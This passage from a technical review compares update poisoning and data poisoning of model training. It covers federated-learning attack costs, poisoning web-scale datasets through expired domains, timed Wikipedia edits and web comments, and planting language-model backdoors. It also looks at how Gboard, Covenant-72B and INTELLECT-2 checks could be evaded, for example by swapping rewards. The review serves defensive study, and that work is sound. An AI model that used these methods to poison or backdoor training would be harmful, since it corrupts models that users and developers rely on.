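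4. Use these updates to find a harmful update that the server's aggregator will accept.
5. Send it from the compromised devices and from a large number of fake ones.

This attacker falls between one who uses only fake devices and one who uses only compromised devices. All three send arbitrary updates, so this attacker is not a middle case between data poisoning and update poisoning. The generated pictures only help to craft the updates.

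Mozaffari and colleagues assumed that a hijacked device, such as a traffic camera or a router, costs $1 and that 1% of such devices already run the target application. An attacker who wants 100 devices with real data must therefore buy 10,000 and discard the rest, while one who needs only a single device with real data can buy about 100 and install the application on the others.

They tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 with about 1,000 honest participants. In the table, attackers make up 10% of all participants, and the last four columns give the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

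| Rule | Accuracy without attack | 112 fake ($112) | 1 real, 110 fake ($111) | 5 real, 106 fake ($500) | 100 real ($10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 76.1% | 27.0 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 83.7% | 39.8 | 54.2 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 83.4% | 1.3 | 35.2 | 47.8 | 49.3 |
| Norm bounding, τ = 0.5 | 78.9% | 26.3 | 29.4 | 34.1 | 37.1 |

With data from five real devices, the attacker could do almost as much harm as with 100. The real data helped most under Multi-Krum, which discarded the crude updates from purely fake participants but accepted the better-informed ones. The image generator was essential. When the attacker instead copied the five devices' pictures to the fake participants, the loss under Multi-Krum was only 6.5 points, because the copies made the simulated updates too similar to one another.

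With norm bounding, which worked well in the production-scale simulations, accuracy fell by 26 to 37 points here. Mozaffari and colleagues found that the defense became less effective late in training. Honest updates shrink as the model improves, but attackers can keep sending updates of the maximum length. A tighter threshold limits attackers more but also slows honest learning. With the threshold τ set to 2, the model reached 83.7% accuracy without an attack, but 100 compromised participants lowered it by 73.7 points, compared with 37.1 points at τ = 0.5.

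The low prices depend on the size of the system as well as on the assumed $1 per device. An attacker would need about 1.1 million fake participants to make up 10% of a service with ten million honest users, and the operator would have to fail to notice them joining. For a system with 1,000 users, a few hundred dollars might be enough.

### The disagreement in 2026

Researchers still disagree about which attacker deserves more attention. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes data poisoning as "only minimally effective" at reducing a model's accuracy, while *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes update poisoning as "far inferior" to data poisoning in practicality.

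The two groups measure different things. Mouri and colleagues want to lower accuracy on all inputs, and they cite earlier work, including the production-scale study, as evidence that data poisoning is weak. Liu and colleagues want a factory inspection system to mistake one chosen class of image for another while otherwise working normally. They train an image generator to produce pictures of the first class labelled as the second, and report an attack success rate 83.97% higher on average than that of earlier methods. They argue that update poisoning is complicated and expensive, requires extensive permissions on the device and is easier to detect. Both groups could be right, because Mouri and colleagues' claim is about the harm an attacker can do with a given kind of access, while Liu and colleagues' is mainly about how easily an attacker can get that access.

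Neither claim specifies a contamination level, although the level can change the answer. In tests that Shejwalkar reports, update poisoners lowered FEMNIST accuracy under Multi-Krum from 85.8% to 80.9% when they made up 10% of participants and to 23.7% when they made up 20%. At 0.01%, accuracy fell by at most 1 point. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* that differences in datasets, attack settings and metrics make it hard to compare methods or judge their relevance to real systems.

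Mouri and colleagues accept that a successful attack usually needs about 20% of participants, or 200,000 devices in a system of one million. They agree with Shejwalkar and colleagues that coordinating so many devices is impractical, and propose malware that makes each infected device craft its own harmful update without contacting the others. They report that this attack gets past eight defences. However, the malware must still take control of the training software on each device. The malware campaigns they cite as precedents show that attackers can infect devices without being noticed, but those campaigns had other purposes, such as stealing data.

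Even the two aims are not sharply distinct. Liu and colleagues report that their attack reduces accuracy on the main task by less than 8.87%, which they treat as an acceptable side effect. A loss near that limit would exceed any that Shejwalkar and colleagues reported for data poisoners who made up 0.1% of participants and were trying to lower accuracy.

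## Deployed systems: who can send updates and who can send only data

Whether arbitrary updates or poisoned data deserve more attention depends partly on what contributors to real systems can do, and several operators have published enough detail to establish this. Anyone with a web page can supply data to a future language or image model, but only participants in a federated or internet-wide training run can send updates. Google has recently begun training some of its phone keyboard models without accepting updates from phones.

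### Expired domains and timed edits

Most poisoning research assumes that the poison is already in the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could put it there.

The first attack works because many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions. Maintainers publish these lists instead of the images because of copyright, privacy and storage, and users download the images themselves. Some of the domains expire before a user downloads the images, and an attacker can buy those domains and put different images at the same addresses.

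In 2023, an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by buying $60 worth of expired domains. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. Expired domains hosted 6.48% of PubFig, a 2010 dataset of celebrity faces, compared with 0.71% of LAION-400M, released in 2021. Even when COYO-700M was first released in August 2022, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for less than $1,000, because some domains had lapsed while its maintainers spent nearly a year collecting the addresses.

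The buyer of a domain controls the pictures but not the captions, so this is a form of clean-label poisoning. The attacker can, however, buy domains whose captions already suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total. A model trained on the altered copy gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases. In a second test, replacing the same number of pictures made a filter for explicit images flag a chosen picture more than 90% of the time.

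They also bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

The second route is through Wikipedia, where a malicious edit usually lasts only until an editor notices and reverts it. Developers train on snapshots of the site. Twice a month, a program makes a snapshot of the English edition by copying the articles in a fixed order over nearly a day. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when the program would reach a given article. Roughly a third of reversions take more than an hour, so an edit made shortly before the program arrives will often be copied into the snapshot, and it stays there even if an editor later reverts the page.

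They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way. This assumes that Wikipedia would not block or slow down an account that edits hundreds of thousands of pages. It probably would, so the estimate is more informative about a small attack on chosen articles. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

### Web poisoning since 2023

The defence against bought domains is a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The maintainer publishes a hash of each original picture, and the downloader discards any picture that doesn't match. Six of the datasets now include hashes, and the most popular download tool can check them. Discarding mismatches makes the dataset much smaller, because website owners often resize and re-encode their pictures, which changes the hash just as an attack would. Of the 3.3 million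 pictures in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommended copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day and applying the corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. They had no comparable remedy for general web crawls, which have no trusted original to compare with.

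These crawls supply most of the text for language models, and an attacker can get text into them by posting comments on other people's web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced the comments with poison and ran the tools that developers use to prepare training text. The poison survived text extraction on 71.9% of the pages, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page puts poison into the training data.

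At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, the number that planted a gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But an attacker can skip pages without comments. The chance of success on the remaining pages is about 4%, so about 6,300 comments would be enough if the crawler visits those pages. An attacker would probably need more, because Graf and colleagues, for ethical reasons, posted nothing on live sites, where moderators, spam filters and login requirements could have blocked some comments.

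Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In a further test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the poison for gibberish backdoors but preserved about two thirds of the false claims they had planted, which looked more like ordinary text.

People already publish such material on purpose. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of three tools that opponents of AI use against web crawlers. One, Poison Fountain, serves text and code with deliberate mistakes. The other two are "tarpits", which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. The researchers found 564 documents from these tools in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb, a published dataset for training language models.

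The researchers checked Poison Fountain's code samples by hand and found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of them. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public filter for training code, compared with 95.0% of real code. The filters check a document's format, not whether its content is correct. Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the share of tarpit text that passed from 16.4% to 91.9%. The one page in FineWeb shows that poison from strangers can reach a training set, but it is not evidence of harm to any model.

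### A phone keyboard that stopped asking for updates

Google's keyboard, Gboard, was for years the standard example of a system in which contributors send updates. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes how it worked. In each round, hundreds to thousands of phones trained the current model on what their owners had typed and sent back updates. Each phone also sent an attestation token, which let the server verify the software's integrity and was meant to keep out botnets.

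*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which a timer made each phone wait at least 24 hours before joining another round, and a typical round needed 6,500 phones. The wait was meant to protect privacy, but it also limited how often an attacker who controlled only a few phones could take part.

In September 2026, Google described a replacement that it already uses to train Gboard models. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) set out the design in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. A phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once. The server computes the gradients inside trusted execution environments, or enclaves. These protected areas of a processor hide their contents from the machine's operator and let outsiders verify which program is running. A public policy lists the programs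 that may decrypt the data. Google researchers had outlined this approach in *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024).

Google made the change to improve privacy and to train faster. For a Japanese model, the old system took 38 days to train on data from 8.5 million phones, whereas the new one collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days before training began. The change also greatly reduces what a poisoner can do. Someone who has modified the app can no longer send an arbitrary update, only data that the approved program will accept. They also do not receive the model during training, and must choose their poisoned data before it starts. The server may use the same upload several times, but in a 5,000-round run for an English model it used no upload more than three times. In the old system, a phone could take part in up to eight of 5,000 rounds and compute a new update each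 time.

Shejwalkar and colleagues considered two attacks practical. Unless an attacker breaks into the enclave, the new design allows only one of them, data poisoning prepared in advance.

### Open training over the internet

By contrast, some projects let strangers send updates for very large models. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a language model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using computers that anyone could connect. Each participant, or peer, needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, and far fewer people have those than have phones.

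Each peer keeps a full copy of the model. In every round, it takes 30 training steps on text the system assigns it, compresses the resulting change in the weights and uploads it to online storage. All peers then download the selected changes and average them. To save bandwidth, a peer sends only 64 of every 4,096 values and rounds each to two bits. This prevents a malicious peer from sending most possible updates in any one round, but it can still choose which weights to change and in which direction.

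A central program called the validator decides which changes count. It runs quick checks on every peer, such as whether the peer's copy of the model is up to date. For a sample of peers, it also measures the model's loss on a little text before and after applying the peer's change. A peer whose change lowers the loss more on random text than on its assigned text gets a negative score, because it has probably copied someone else's work. The system also scales the changes relative to their median length so that no single peer can dominate the average. An earlier version of the system, described in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), trained a model with 1.2 billion weights.

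These checks should catch a peer that tries to ruin the model outright. They are less suited to catching backdoors, because a small sample of ordinary text will not contain the trigger. The finished model performed about as well on standard tests as models of similar size trained in conventional data centres, so no participant did obvious damage, but this result does not show that the system could withstand a determined attacker.

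Peers in this system hold the whole model and can download one another's changes. *Agora* (2026) describes an open training network that restricts this access by splitting the model so that no participant ever holds all the weights. Participants still exchange gradients and intermediate results, so the split mainly limits what an attacker can see.

### INTELLECT-2: outside data and trusted updates

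The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. Outside computers generated the training data, and a trusted cluster computed all the updates (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*).

The project used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. An outside worker downloads a recent copy of the model and uses it to write solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The worker returns these reasoning traces with a reward for each. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty for missing a target length. For each problem, the trusted cluster compares the rewards of 16 attempts and trains the model to make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.

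Workers have an incentive to cheat by running a smaller, cheaper model. To prevent this, they must submit a compact record of the model's internal values, taken every 32 tokens while generating each trace. A trusted validator can recompute these values up to 100 times faster than the worker generated the text, and it only needs to check a random sample. Making the record slows the worker by about 1%. The validator also checks that the worker used its assigned problems, did not cut its answers short and reported numbers within set limits. A worker that fails is removed from the network and pays a penalty.

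This is good evidence that the right model wrote the text, but weaker evidence that the reward is correct. Workers run the tests for programming problems on their own machines, so they can report a false reward of 1 and stay within the limits. Suppose 4 of a worker's 16 attempts at a problem are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct attempts score 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If the worker swaps the rewards, the average becomes 0.75, so the correct attempts score 0.75 below average and the wrong ones 0.25 above. Each attempt then pushes the model just as hard in the opposite direction.

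Swapping rewards is a form of label flipping and has the same limits. If workers swap the rewards on a share α of otherwise similar problems, the average update shrinks to 1 − 2α times the size it would have without the attack, ignoring the length penalty and the cluster's own safeguards. Swapping rewards on 10% of the problems shrinks the update by a fifth, and reversing its direction would require swapping them on more than half.

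A worker could also generate many attempts at an assigned problem and choose which ones to submit. The published checks might not catch this, because every submission would be genuine output from the right model.

### Access in the documented systems

| System | What a contributor sends | What it sees | How often it can act | What is checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image datasets published as lists | Pictures at listed addresses, but not captions | The list, but not the model | At any time before a download | Hashes, if the dataset has them and the downloader uses them |
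| Wikipedia snapshots | Article text | The articles and the snapshot schedule | At any time, but the edit must last until the next snapshot | Volunteers review edits |
| General web crawls | Pages and comments | Public filtering tools, but not the model | At any time, if a crawler visits | Format, language and apparent quality |
| Gboard, 2023 system | Model updates | The current model | In selected rounds, at least 24 hours apart | Integrity of the phone's software |
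| Gboard, 2026 system | Encrypted training data | The list of approved programs, but not the model during training | One upload before training | Which program may use the data |
| Covenant-72B | Compressed model updates | All the weights and other peers' updates | Every round, if selected | Effect on loss for a sample, length and signs of copying |
| INTELLECT-2 | Reasoning traces and rewards | All the weights, slightly out of date | Every training step | Which model wrote the text, choice of problems and range of rewards |

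Contributors who can send updates need the current weights to compute them, while most contributors who can send only data see nothing of the model. INTELLECT-2 is the exception, because its workers send only data but can see the weights. This makes it the closest to Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments, in which an attacker who could send only data saw the weights in every round. But INTELLECT-2's workers have less freedom than that attacker because they cannot choose their own problems or write the text themselves without risking detection.

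### Computing gradients centrally

An operator can limit how contributors change the model by no longer accepting updates and computing the gradients itself, as Google and Prime Intellect do. An attacker can then produce only gradients that some contributed data would yield.

Sending data instead of updates did not compromise privacy in INTELLECT-2, because the data were solutions to published problems. With a keyboard, what people type leaves their phones. Enclaves are supposed to keep it hidden from Google, but Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the current generation has known weaknesses. The operator must also do the computing that the phones would otherwise do. This was manageable for the Gboard models, which needed as few as 14 machines, but the largest so far has only 10 million weights. Much larger models may need enclaves with graphics processors.

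Encryption also makes poisoned data harder to find. Nobody at Google can look through the uploads for suspicious text, so any filter has to run inside the enclave as part of an approved program. These programs are public, which lets outsiders verify the privacy protections but also lets an attacker study the filter. The operator can keep filtering rules secret if they apply to one user's data at a time, but a filter that compares users, as most robust aggregators do, would have to be public.

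### Clipping updates

If contributors must send updates, the operator can shorten any that exceed a maximum length. Xu and colleagues used a maximum of 5 for a British English model trained on 6,500 phones per round. One phone could therefore move the average by at most 5/6,500, or about 0.0008, and 65 phones could move it by at most 0.05.

Gboard also adds random noise to protect privacy. For this model, the noise added to each weight of the summed update had a standard deviation of about 35, seven times the length of the longest permitted update. This would overwhelm the update from a single malicious phone in a single round. But the noise has no consistent direction, so many phones that shift the model the same way over many rounds could still have an effect.

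Clipping takes little computation, but setting the maximum update size can be difficult. When Xu and colleagues had the system adjust it automatically, a German model made no progress for the first 1,000 rounds.

In the 2023 Gboard system, each phone clipped its own update, so an attacker with a modified app could skip the clipping. A server that sees each update can clip it again, but some Gboard models used secure aggregation, which improves privacy by showing the server only the sum. For those models, the operator had to rely on the phone's software to enforce the clipping. Secure aggregation uses whole numbers that wrap around at a limit, like the hours on a clock, and the limit must be large enough to hold the sum of all the honest updates. A modified phone can submit any number below that limit, so it could shift an entry of the sum as far as all the phones in the round could together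 if each sent the largest value that clipping allows.

The new Gboard design avoids this conflict by running the whole private training procedure inside the enclave. Covenant-72B avoids it because it has no privacy to protect, since its updates are public and its training text came from the web.

### Attesting the software

Attestation gives the server evidence that a contributor is running the approved software. If it works, an attacker cannot skip the clipping or replace the update, and can only choose the data. Attestation also makes it harder to attack with large numbers of simulated phones, which Mozaffari and colleagues identified as much cheaper than taking over real ones.

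Gboard's token is a fairly light form of this. It contains no device identifiers, and the server discards it before combining the updates. This helps privacy, but the server cannot use the token to recognise a phone that has misbehaved before. Daly and colleagues mention a stricter form in Intel's OpenFL, where each contributor trains inside an enclave on its own machine, and the server checks which code ran there before accepting the update. Every contributor then needs a suitable processor. A group of hospitals could buy them, but a project open to everyone would exclude people by requiring them. An attacker who owns the machine also has plenty of time to try to break the enclave, which would defeat the protection.

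### Proving that an update came from valid data

Boudou and colleagues suggest that a contributor could instead supply a zero-knowledge proof that it computed its update from permitted data. This would keep the data private, and the server would not have to trust the contributor's hardware.

A zero-knowledge proof of training has to cover every arithmetic step, and producing one generally takes far more computation than the training itself. This is hard for a phone, and harder still when the network has billions of weights. INTELLECT-2's checks take very little computation because they are not zero-knowledge. The validator has the weights and the full text, so it can run the model again on a sample. Giving the validator the full text is acceptable for mathematics problems but not for private messages.

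"Valid" in such a proof also means only that the data satisfy the stated rules. If someone types a false claim into Gboard every day for a month, the genuine app will process real keystrokes, compute the gradient correctly and send an update within the length limit. The same attack would work if Google computed the gradient itself. The hashes for image datasets likewise show only that a picture is the one the maintainer originally listed, not that it was harmless then.

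An operator can close this last gap only for some tasks. For programming problems, Prime Intellect could have a trusted machine rerun the tests and correct any false rewards, though this would use some extra computing. There is no such test for what a person types or what a website owner publishes.
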